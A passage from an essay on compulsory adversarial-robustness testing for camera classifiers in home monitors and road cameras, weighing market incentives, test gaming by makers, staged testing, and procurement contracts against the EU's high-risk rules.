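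Adversarial tests are also only weakly linked to real attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues found phishers using simple tricks they could apply by hand, and nobody has documented an adversarial perturbation against a home monitor outside research. If a test were compulsory, makers might also train their models just to pass it. Lo and Patel's results suggest that a model trained to withstand the official perturbation could still be vulnerable to a patch.

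Buyers can't judge robustness for themselves. A parent can't compute a light flicker that would fool a camera's classifier, and if the camera misses a child climbing, she can't tell whether the cause was an attack or an ordinary error. A maker that spends money on robustness therefore can't easily prove it to her or charge more for it, while a rival can save the money and advertise 99% accuracy.

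Compulsory testing is easier to defend if it starts with conditions that also occur without an attacker, such as a frozen picture, unstable Wi-Fi, a failing lamp or reflective clothing at night. These tests are fairly cheap and would improve the product even if nobody attacked it. Tests with adaptive attacks could come next, for products whose makers invite people to rely on an alarm while nobody is watching. Publishing the results might do more good than setting a single pass mark, since a care home and a family with a healthy baby don't need the same recall.

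Even without such a law, a road authority can write the tests into its contract, withhold payment until the camera passes, and require a new report after each update. Parents can't negotiate such terms, so they have more to gain from compulsory testing. But the EU's high-risk rules will probably cover junction cameras and leave out most crib monitors.
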